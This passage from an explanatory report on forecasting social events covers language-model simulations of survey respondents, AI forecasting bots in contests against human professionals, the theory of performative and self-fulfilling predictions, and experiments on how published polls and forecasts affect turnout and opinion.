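| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of effects, relative to real effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Richer profiles removed roughly half of each distortion. It is less clear whether they also prevent stereotyping. Peng and colleagues found that the detailed twins' answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the real people. In Park's study, predictions from the combined profiles matched the person's answers slightly more often than they matched the demographic prediction. The two results may again differ because of how closely the profiles related to the questions.

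Simulated people can also be too rational. Peng and colleagues' digital twins tended to answer correctly factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. In Park's economic games, richer profiles did not reduce the excess rationality.

A model may also reproduce a result that was in its training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option already selected for them. The digital twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one. Such leakage makes simulations look most accurate on well-known findings, where they are least useful. It also limits what a simulation of a past election can show, because the result may be in the training data. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model on answers that people gave after its training data ended. An election forecast would also have to be tested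 on a vote held after that point, with the profiles and prompts fixed beforehand.

### When simulated people interact

Simulating a survey requires separate answers from each person, but a riot or a hit song depends on how people respond to one another. In *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 simulated residents of a small town talked and made plans over two days of game time. The researchers tracked how news of a Valentine's Day party and of a resident's campaign for mayor spread among them. They also checked 453 answers about who knew whom and found that 1.3% were invented. The study tested whether the behaviour was believable, but it did not compare how fast the news spread with data from a real town, so it could not show that the simulation was accurate.

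Comparing a simulated society with a real one is hard even when data exist. Kertész and colleagues point out that many different settings of a simulation can reproduce the same known facts, so a good match does not show that the simulated people behave for the right reasons. They call for tests on data not used to build the model. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that in long simulations, simulated people may gradually lose their original characters and start to behave alike, and that a simulation of a real event may simply repeat what the model has read about it.

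Small errors in simulating individuals can change the predicted outcome for the whole group. In Granovetter's model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and that number is the person's threshold. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, nearly everyone riots once the standard deviation of the thresholds exceeds about 12.2. Suppose the real standard deviation is 13, but the simulated people vary only 87% as much as real ones. Their standard deviation is then 11.3, and the simulated riot stops after a few people, even if the average threshold is right.

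### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a program that runs one or more language models through a series of research steps, and it does not need to imitate anyone. The system made by the company Cassi, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability.

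Metaculus, a forecasting website, has published the instructions for its own, simpler bots. Each bot receives a summary of the news and has to write how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

Forecasting contests between language-model systems and people are a much better test than most of the studies of tweets, because the questions concern events that have not happened yet. No model can have had access to the answers, and no researcher can adjust the method to fit the result.

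### Contests between AI systems and people

In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But the ranking was close. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August with a bot in first place and humans in second and third. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

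Ranking first in an open contest partly reflects effort, since a program can follow every question and update its forecasts at any hour. Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison with ten professional forecasters selected for their skill. In spring 2026, the professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus took each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by 15 March.

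For a yes-or-no question, the score of the bots against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots had an average score of −20.03, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was −0.26 on questions from May to August. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

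A statistical tie makes a large difference between the teams unlikely, but it does not prove that they are equal. The margin of error in the spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The tie also depended on combining bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots did not help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with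 time. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where the market price is a forecast. A system that copied the price would do well on these questions, so the price is the right baseline for them.

AI forecasts of political events are also starting to be published before the outcomes are known. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the probabilities and reasoning given by three AI systems alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, and notes which questions have since been settled.

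### Which limits AI forecasters change

AI systems make good forecasts available for far more questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI system can answer immediately. The systems can also combine more documents than a person has time to read. Their probabilities must also be fairly well calibrated, because the scoring formula heavily penalises overconfidence. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the professionals give it 10%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. One such mistake in 99 questions would lower their average by 2.3, almost twice the gap in the spring.

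In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, all this mainly reduces learning error, although searching more widely can also reduce irreducible error. But a tie with professionals does not show how much error remains, since two forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always tie. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also by Scott Alexander, points out that contests can rank forecasters but do not place them on an absolute scale. Even the best AI forecaster would not have predicted which song would win in each of Music Lab's eight worlds.

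News searches also cannot find what nobody has written down. An AI system that read everything published about Iran in September 1977 would probably have judged the country stable, as the CIA did, because people were hiding their opinions. Forecasting also depends on somebody asking the right question. Contest questions mostly concern things that already seem possible and will be settled within months, so the results are little evidence of whether a system could predict a crisis set off by a small fare increase when nobody expects one.

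Giving extra weight to the status quo works well on average but could make a forecaster slow to recognise a sharp change. Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one. A single surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a long series of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence of poor calibration in that field.

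Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts. A minister may want to compare what will happen if the government raises fares with what will happen if it does not. In a test about a year ago, AI systems were significantly worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of a decision. A government may raise fares because the economy is already in trouble, so protests could follow fare increases without being caused by them. Adding more facts about the economy helps only if they include those that affect both fares and protests. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game. In the game, unlike in a real country, researchers can return to a saved position, change one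 decision and play on many times, then compare the forecasts with the decision's actual effect.

The contests also avoid the problem of people reacting to forecasts, because a bot's prediction rarely affects the outcome. Predictions could start to affect outcomes as more people consult the same few systems. If thousands of depositors ask whether their bank will fail and receive a worrying answer, some will withdraw their money, making the bank more likely to fail.

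## Whether a published forecast can come true when people react to it

Since the 1920s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a published forecast can be accurate when people react to it, as drivers do to a traffic warning. It often can if the forecaster knows how people will react, but an accurate forecast may still be useless or harmful.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

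*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In his 1928 thesis, Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who learn of a forecast can act in ways that make it false. The philosopher Roger Buck later described a typical case, discussed at length in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026). An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut doesn't happen and the price may even rise.

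The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite effect in 1948 and named it the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumour. Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so even a sound one cannot repay all its depositors at once. The size of the effect depends on who hears the forecast. Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, points out that news of a coming bank run has a very different effect on the front page of a leading newspaper than in a student paper.

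People's reactions can make a forecast fail or come true, which makes it hard to judge a forecaster by results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon have to return to hospital, so that staff can offer them extra care. If the care works, these patients stay well and the model seems to have been wrong. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a high risk by stopping life-saving treatment. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, although treatment would save 40 of them. If doctors stop treating all 100 and nearly all die, the model will look about right in the hospital's records.

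*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling forecasts are a special problem because they hide the mistakes behind them. Sometimes a forecast changes only how people measure the outcome. For example, a teacher who expects a student to do well may mark the student's essay generously, even if the prediction did not affect what the student wrote.

### A forecast that allows for the reaction

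In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can avoid Morgenstern's problem by accounting for how people will react to the forecast. That same year, Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to election forecasts.

Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the outcome always lies between a minimum k and a maximum K. They also assumed that R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under these assumptions, at least one forecast comes true.

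The proof is short when there is only one quantity to forecast. Let

g(p) = R(p) − p

The outcome can't be lower than k, so g(k) is zero or positive. It can't be higher than K, so g(K) is zero or negative. If either is zero, that forecast comes true. Otherwise g is positive at k and negative at K, and because it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between them. At that point R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which Grunberg and Modigliani used, extends the result to forecasts of several quantities together, such as the vote shares of five parties.

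Suppose a candidate would receive 60% of the vote if the published forecast showed an even race. Every point above 50% in the forecast costs her 0.2 points, because some voters switch to the underdog:

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2(p − 0.5)

If a candidate's vote share is 0.7 − 0.2p when a pollster publishes a forecast of p, she receives 58% after a forecast of 60%, and 58.4% after a forecast of 58%. The forecast comes true only when p = 0.7 − 0.2p, so p is 0.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 58.3%.

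If people follow a forecast instead of opposing it, more than one possible forecast may come true. Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast of the share of depositors who will withdraw their savings from a bank. If the forecast is 20% or less, 5% withdraw. If it is 60% or more, 95% do, and between these points the share rises in a straight line. A forecast of 5%, 32% or 95% would then come true. Granovetter's condition for a riot to stop growing, F(r) = r, has the same form, with the share of people rioting, r, in place of the forecast. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would be equally accurate, but the bank would probably survive only if the regulator published 5%.

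### What the theorem assumes

Harel collects several objections to the assumption of continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can receive 50% or 60% of the vote but nothing in between, so the result cannot change smoothly. Newspapers round their numbers, so voters respond the same way to 42.6% and 43.4%. Shoppers may react more strongly to a price rise from $39 to $40 than to one from $38 to $39.

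Small jumps make little difference, however. If a newspaper rounds the pollster's 58.3% to 58%, the candidate receives 58.4%, which also rounds to 58%. In a city with a million voters, one vote changes a candidate's share by only 0.0001 percentage points, so it hardly matters that votes are whole numbers.

Large jumps are a problem, and they are common because institutions often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed level. Suppose a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70%, and one student has a 60% chance without tutoring and an 85% chance with it. No forecast can match her actual chance, because any forecast below 70% gets her a tutor and raises her chance to 85%, while any forecast of 70% or more leaves it at 60%.

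The school could publish both numbers, 60% without a tutor and 85% with one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a bank could similarly predict a borrower's default risk at each interest rate. They warn that this doesn't solve the whole problem, because customers may also change their finances to get a better score. The school would also need to know how much tutoring helps, which it can't learn from records in which every weak student had a tutor.

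A forecaster must also know R, the way people will react. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that anyone who can forecast accurately in private must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and so can work out the effect of publishing. This is true of a forecaster with a complete theory of people's behaviour, but most forecasters in earlier sections relied on correlations. Google could estimate flu levels from searches without knowing how patients would respond to the estimates. Correlations can also change when people adapt to a policy based on them, a point economists call the Lucas critique.

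Partial knowledge of the reaction still helps. Suppose each point above 50% in the published forecast actually lowers the candidate's vote share by 0.4 points, twice as much as the pollster thinks. If the pollster publishes 58.3%, she receives 56.7%, an error of 1.7 points. A pollster who ignored the reaction and published 60% would be wrong by 4 points.

The simple theorem also assumes that people see only one forecast. Suppose voters respond to the average of two, and a rival who ignores the reaction publishes 60%. With the original reaction of 0.2 points, the pollster should now publish 58.2%, but must know what the rival will publish to work this out. If both pollsters allow for the reaction and for each other's forecasts, both will publish 58.3% and be right. The adjustment is small here because voters react weakly. It could be much harder to calculate with a stronger reaction, or with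 dozens of forecasters who do not know one another's plans.

### Inventive and hostile reactions

In 1963, Buck set out four conditions for calling a forecast reflexive. Whether the forecast comes true must depend on whether it is public. Publishing it, or keeping it private, must have been necessary for people to hold the beliefs that affected the outcome. People must have believed the forecast and acted on it, or they would have if they had known of it. Finally, something about its publication or the effects must have been abnormal or at least unexpected.

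Harel objects that Buck's test requires knowing what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private, which nobody can observe. He instead calls a theory self-defeating if its earlier forecasts were right but its later ones were wrong because people believed and acted on them. Researchers can check the accuracy of both sets of forecasts, but a theory can also start to fail because of drift, so they still have to show that people's reaction was the cause. They could do so by giving the forecast to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

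Both definitions treat a forecast as either true or false. Michelson describes the philosopher Matthew Kopec's version, in which a forecast is reflexive if it changes the probability of the event. This suits modern forecasts better because many of them are probabilities, and because a forecast can change how some people vote without changing who wins.

Harel distinguishes three kinds of self-defeating reaction:

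| Kind | Can the forecaster predict the reaction? | Do people want the forecast to fail? | Can a published forecast come true, according to Harel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | No | Yes if R is continuous, otherwise perhaps not |
| Strong | No | No | No |
| Vicious | Yes or no | Yes | No |

The farmers who plant less wheat are an example of a weak reaction. A strong reaction involves something new. In Harel's hypothetical example, astronomers correctly calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, but an engineer who hears the forecast invents a way to stop it. Harel also gives a real example of a self-defeating forecast, though the reaction did not necessarily involve an invention. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to become extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International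 Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classifying it as endangered.

A forecast can come true even if people react strongly to it. If nobody can predict the reaction, nobody can calculate which forecast will come true, but one may still come true by luck. A forecaster could also give a 20% chance that someone will find a solution, and be well calibrated over many such cases. Harel accepts that people can be inventive when nobody has published a forecast, so the difficulty of predicting inventions is not unique to published forecasts. He argues only that a published forecast can make an invention more likely.

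In the vicious case, people try to prove the forecaster wrong. The forecaster has to publish a number first, and the opponents can then choose any other outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first, but they thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees. If a government caps the price of wheat, for example, farmers may deliberately grow less than the government's economist predicted, so that the shortage makes the cap look too low. Harel admits that such cases would be hard to verify, because the producers would hide what they were doing.

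The argument also assumes that the opponents can determine the outcome by themselves. If only 1% of voters want to embarrass a pollster, they can change a candidate's share by at most one percentage point.

### Models that change their own data

In machine learning, people often use a model to make thousands of decisions, and those decisions change the data they later use to judge or retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this problem. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is one that does something, such as making a promise by saying "I promise".

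Let θ stand for the settings of a model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those settings. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same for every θ. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by squaring the error. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that result from using this model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that would result from using it, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

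A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it charged everyone the same interest, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would miss a payment. But the bank charges more to people it considers risky, which makes it harder for them to pay. Each point by which a group's forecast exceeds 50% raises its rate of missed payments by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points. The two groups' forecasts always add up to 100%, so the table gives only group A's.

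| Model | Forecast for group A | Actual rate in group A | Average squared error, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts come true, like the pollster's forecast of 58.3%. The optimal model is not calibrated, as it overstates group A's rate by nearly seven points. It still has the smallest error because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' rates further apart, which makes it easier to predict whether each borrower will pay. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore prefer the model that causes the most missed payments in group A.

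A stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. Researchers can check that a model is stable using only data from its own deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to show it is optimal, researchers also need to know how people would have reacted to every other model.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. If the bank first forecasts that 70% of group A will miss a payment, 74% do. It retrains the model to predict 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. Retraining again to predict 74.8% raises the rate to 74.96%. The forecasts approach the stable value of 75%, but retraining will never lead the bank to the optimal forecast of 83.3%.

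Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining settles down in this way. Their result depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Researchers measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of earth. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If two models differ by some distance, their retrained versions differ by at most

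ε × β ÷ γ

times that distance. If this factor is less than 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable model, whatever model the company started with.

For a single published number and squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the outcome must move less than the forecast. In the election example, the outcome moves by 0.2 points for each point the forecast moves. If the election were repeated and the pollster published each result as the next forecast, the forecasts would be 60%, 58%, 58.4% and 58.32%, and would soon settle at 58.3%.

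Suppose instead that the outcome moves 1.5 points in the opposite direction for every point in the forecast. If the pollster's forecast is one point above the value that would come true, the result is 1.5 points below that value. If the pollster publishes that result as the next forecast, the next result is 2.25 points above the value. The 1954 theorem implies that some forecast would come true, but this pollster's forecasts get further from it each time. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of their conditions on the loss and the sensitivity is dropped, retraining can fail to converge.

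They also found that when people react only weakly, a stable model is nearly optimal. The distance between the stable model and the optimal one is at most 2Lε ÷ γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. A company whose predictions have little effect on people can therefore retrain its model regularly and lose little by settling for a stable model. But the company has to know that the effect is small, and these guarantees do not cover cases where a slight change in the model abruptly changes how people react.

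### Calibrated forecasts when reactions jump

Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of an outcome that jumps as the forecast changes. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Break-ins at a museum would follow this rule if the museum posted guards on every night when the published chance of a break-in was 50% or more, and thieves broke in on every unguarded night but no others. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the museum posts guards and there is no break-in. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 0%, so the museum posts no guards and thieves break in. The next forecast is 100% again, and the cycle repeats for ever.

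No single number comes true, but the forecaster can choose at random. Suppose a coin toss decides each evening whether to publish 50% or 49.9%. Thieves will break in on about half the nights, and the average forecast will be 49.95%. Whether this counts as a good record depends on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the average forecast match the overall rate of break-ins? | Passes, with 49.95% against 50% |
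| Does it match on nights with a forecast between 45% and 55%? | Passes, with the same figures |
| Do thieves break in on half the nights with a forecast of exactly 50%? | Fails, because they never do |
| Do they break in on 49.9% of the nights with a forecast of exactly 49.9%? | Fails, because they always do |
| Is the squared error smaller than from always guessing 50%? | Fails, because R² is about zero |

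The forecasts pass any test that treats nearly equal numbers nearly the same, but they fail a test that separates 50% from 49.9%. Anyone who noticed this could predict every break-in from the published number.

In 2025 Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that pass such tests, however people react. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had shown only that a true forecast exists when reactions are continuous, not how to find it efficiently. Perdomo's result also covers reactions that jump, and the forecaster doesn't need to know R in advance. It requires that the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value, and that the forecast changes only the outcome, not the facts it is based on. For example, a health forecast may change whether someone develops heart disease, but not how many years they have already smoked.

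The forecaster first chooses a collection of tests. Each test c gives a weight to every combination of the known facts x and the forecast p, and the forecasts pass if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero, where y is the outcome. If c is always 1, the test asks whether forecasts are right on average. If c is 1 for people in one district and 0 for everyone else, the test asks whether they are right on average in that district.

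One suitable method is K29, an algorithm by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. For every possible forecast p, it adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving more weight to those made in similar circumstances and with numbers close to p. It then publishes the p at which these weighted errors cancel out. If the sum is positive for every p, K29 publishes 100%, and if the sum is negative for every p, it publishes 0%.

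In the museum example, suppose the weight is 1 minus the distance between two forecasts, and K29 starts at 100% because it has no past errors to use. Its first six forecasts are 100%, 0%, 50%, 30%, 53% and 38%. Later forecasts gather just above and just below 50%. Perdomo turns this into a finished forecasting method by saving the rule the algorithm used in each round and picking one of these rules at random for every new forecast. The error in the tests shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. This is as fast as in ordinary statistics, where nobody reacts to the forecasts.

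K29's guarantee holds even if an opponent sees every forecast before choosing the outcome. This qualifies Harel's conclusion about people who want a forecast to fail. They can make each forecast badly wrong, as the museum's guards and thieves together do, but they cannot stop the forecaster from passing a fixed set of continuous tests in the long run.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Perdomo also shows that forecasts with such a record can be of little use. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Again, no single forecast matches the resulting probability, but a forecaster can pass every continuous test by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number. The average squared error is then about 0.25, as bad as always guessing 50% for a fair coin,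 and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Suppose the forecaster always says 100% instead. The event then happens 99% of the time, and the average squared error is only 0.01. Always saying 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time and gives the same error. Both forecasts are off by one percentage point, so they are not perfectly calibrated, but their error is 25 times smaller than that of the forecasts that pass the tests. In this example, the forecasts that pass have essentially the largest possible performative risk.

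The introduction to Perdomo's paper describes these forecasts as passing all bounded tests, but the theorem covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. A test that separates forecasts of exactly 50% from slightly higher ones is not continuous, and it would show an error of one point in Perdomo's example and 50 points in the museum's.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proved that forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are also performatively stable, meaning that no rival model covered by the tests has a smaller squared error on the data the forecasts produce. A forecaster who looks only at those data will therefore see no reason to change, although a different forecast might have led to data much easier to predict.

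The standard that economists used in 1954, that the forecast should match the outcome, is therefore too weak. Aiming for a small error is not enough either, because the forecaster who always says 100% achieves one by making the event almost certain. That would be welcome if the event is a student's graduation and terrible if it is a patient's death. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, and data on accuracy cannot determine that.

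### Changing people and learning from them

The results on stable and optimal models mostly concern whole populations, but an organisation usually tests a new model on a sample first. For example, German job centres could use a model to predict which people will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to those at the highest risk. If the training works, many of these people soon find jobs. A model retrained on their records may then underestimate the risk for similar people in other regions who have had no training.

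In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on how much worse a model could do on new people than on its sample. This limit rises with the share of the sample that reacts to the predictions. They conclude that the more a model changes people, the harder it is to learn from the resulting data. In the worst case, people in the sample behave in ways that confirm the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model seems to work very well until an organisation uses it everywhere.

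Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the result with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. They calculated with 95% confidence that a retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.3. They measured error with the logarithmic loss, on which a model that always guesses 50% scores 0.69, so 0.3 is a large allowance. Of that 0.3, 0.01 came from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the 3% whose records had changed.

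A second calculation simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers and assumed that everyone who received it found work. The limit rose as more people took part.

These numbers are upper limits, and the real loss of accuracy could be far smaller. The records did not include any predictions, so Rodemann and colleagues had to treat every change as if a prediction had caused it. The limits are also loose because they allow for almost any reaction without sudden jumps. An agency that knew more about how people react could calculate tighter limits.

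They advise keeping the first model, which the agency trained before anyone had reacted, because it has the strongest guarantee for new people. The agency can still use the later records to estimate how many people change in response to the predictions, and so judge how far to trust the model elsewhere.

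## Measured effects of forecasts on elections, markets, epidemics and public services

The effect of a published forecast on what people do is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same election or epidemic both with and without the forecast. Simple comparisons are misleading. For example, forecasters are most confident about one-sided elections, which have lower turnout anyway, so confident forecasts would coincide with low turnout even if nobody read them. Researchers get better evidence by randomly assigning people to see different forecasts, or by finding cases where an accident or an official rule determined who received one.

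### Whether confident forecasts keep voters at home

In a standard model of turnout, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968, a person votes if

P × B + D > C

P is a person's estimate of the chance that their vote will decide the election, B is the benefit of winning, D is the sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P.

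Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether forecasting a candidate's chance of winning makes a race look more one-sided than forecasting her share of the vote. They showed 4,151 Americans one or both kinds of forecast for an imaginary Senate race, with an expected share of 55% corresponding to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw only the 87% chance expected a landslide, with 64.6% of the vote.

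About 93% of the participants said they would vote, whichever numbers they saw, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Westwood and colleagues therefore had 1,171 people play a game for money. Each player received $15, was randomly assigned to one of two teams and saw a forecast. Voting for the team cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast was 20 points from even odds, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away.

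Players also saw expected vote shares, which had no detectable effect. But the estimated effect per point, 0.13, was not much smaller than the 0.17 for the chance of winning, and it was very uncertain because the shares varied only between 40% and 60%. Although the game is therefore good evidence that lopsided odds discourage people from paying to vote, it is only weak evidence that vote shares have no such effect.

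*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the participants had been underconfident. Gelman could not see where the original study showed this, but its results support Silver's point. People who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's chance at only 69.9%, and those who saw the equivalent vote share put it at 59.6%. Compared with stating the vote share, stating the odds gave people a better idea of who would win but a worse idea of the margin.

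Another critic, Oleg Urminsky, had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen and found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Gelman replied that one such comparison, with 198 people, was too small to rule out an effect, and he remained undecided about the effect on turnout. Urminsky also pointed out that odds distort people's expectations least when a race is close, which is when a few people not voting matters most.

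Experiments in real elections have produced conflicting results on whether expecting a close race raises turnout. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, gave voters polls that suggested either a close or a one-sided race for governor. The polls changed voters' expectations but not their turnout, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that messages describing a close race did raise turnout. They argue that some earlier experiments confused the effect of closeness with the effect of wording, because they compared a message about a close race with a message about something else.

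The largest effect comes from France, where people in some overseas territories used to vote after the mainland exit polls had come out, until a reform changed the timetable. Westwood and colleagues cite an estimate by Rebecca Morton and colleagues that turnout was 12 percentage points lower when voters already had this information. However, an exit poll on election day leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast made weeks earlier, and the reform also changed the day of the vote.

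A fall in turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the leading team reacted differently from those on the trailing team. But in 2016 the audience for forecasts leaned left. Suppose a million people would otherwise vote, half for each candidate, and 300,000 of them follow the forecasts. If two thirds of these followers support candidate A, and 5% on each side stay at home, A loses 10,000 votes and B loses 5,000. B then wins by 0.5 percentage points. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so an effect of this size could have decided Michigan but not the presidency.

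### Joining the winner or helping the loser

Polls may also change whom people support. Voters may move towards the side that is ahead or gaining (a bandwagon effect) or towards the side that is behind (an underdog effect).

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they were to vote for each of three policies. Later in the survey, respondents saw a randomly chosen figure between 20% and 80% for each policy's public support, then answered again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% increased respondents' own support by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public funding of elections, though the last two were not statistically significant on their own. People with weak opinions changed their support the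 most.

Opinion shifted by 8 points when the poll result changed by 60, or about 0.14 points for each point in the poll. At that rate, a poll that is wrong by 3 points would shift opinion by about 0.4 points, much less than the poll's error. But people see many polls, and the experiment did not measure whether the effects of repeated exposure add up or wear off.

In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017) tested whether polls affect support for parties. In January 2014, some of their 3,011 Danish participants read a realistic but invented newspaper article about a poll. In the article, either the Social Democrats, who really had about 21% support, gained or lost five points, or the Conservatives, who had about 4%, gained or lost two. For both parties, participants who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than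 those who read about a loss. Reading about a loss made no significant difference compared with reading no article.

These results support a bandwagon effect on average, but some voters may have sympathised with the losing party, since an average shows only the balance between the two reactions. Dahlgaard and colleagues asked about voting intentions within the same survey, so the effect could have disappeared long before an election.

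### Prediction markets as forecasts and as targets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. People usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. In a study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, prices were closer to the election result than polls were in 451 of 596 comparisons. Nechepurenko cites this study in *Price as Focal Point* (2026) and argues that prices can also coordinate people, because everyone sees the same number and knows that others see it. He expects this to affect donors, journalists and party officials much more than ordinary voters.

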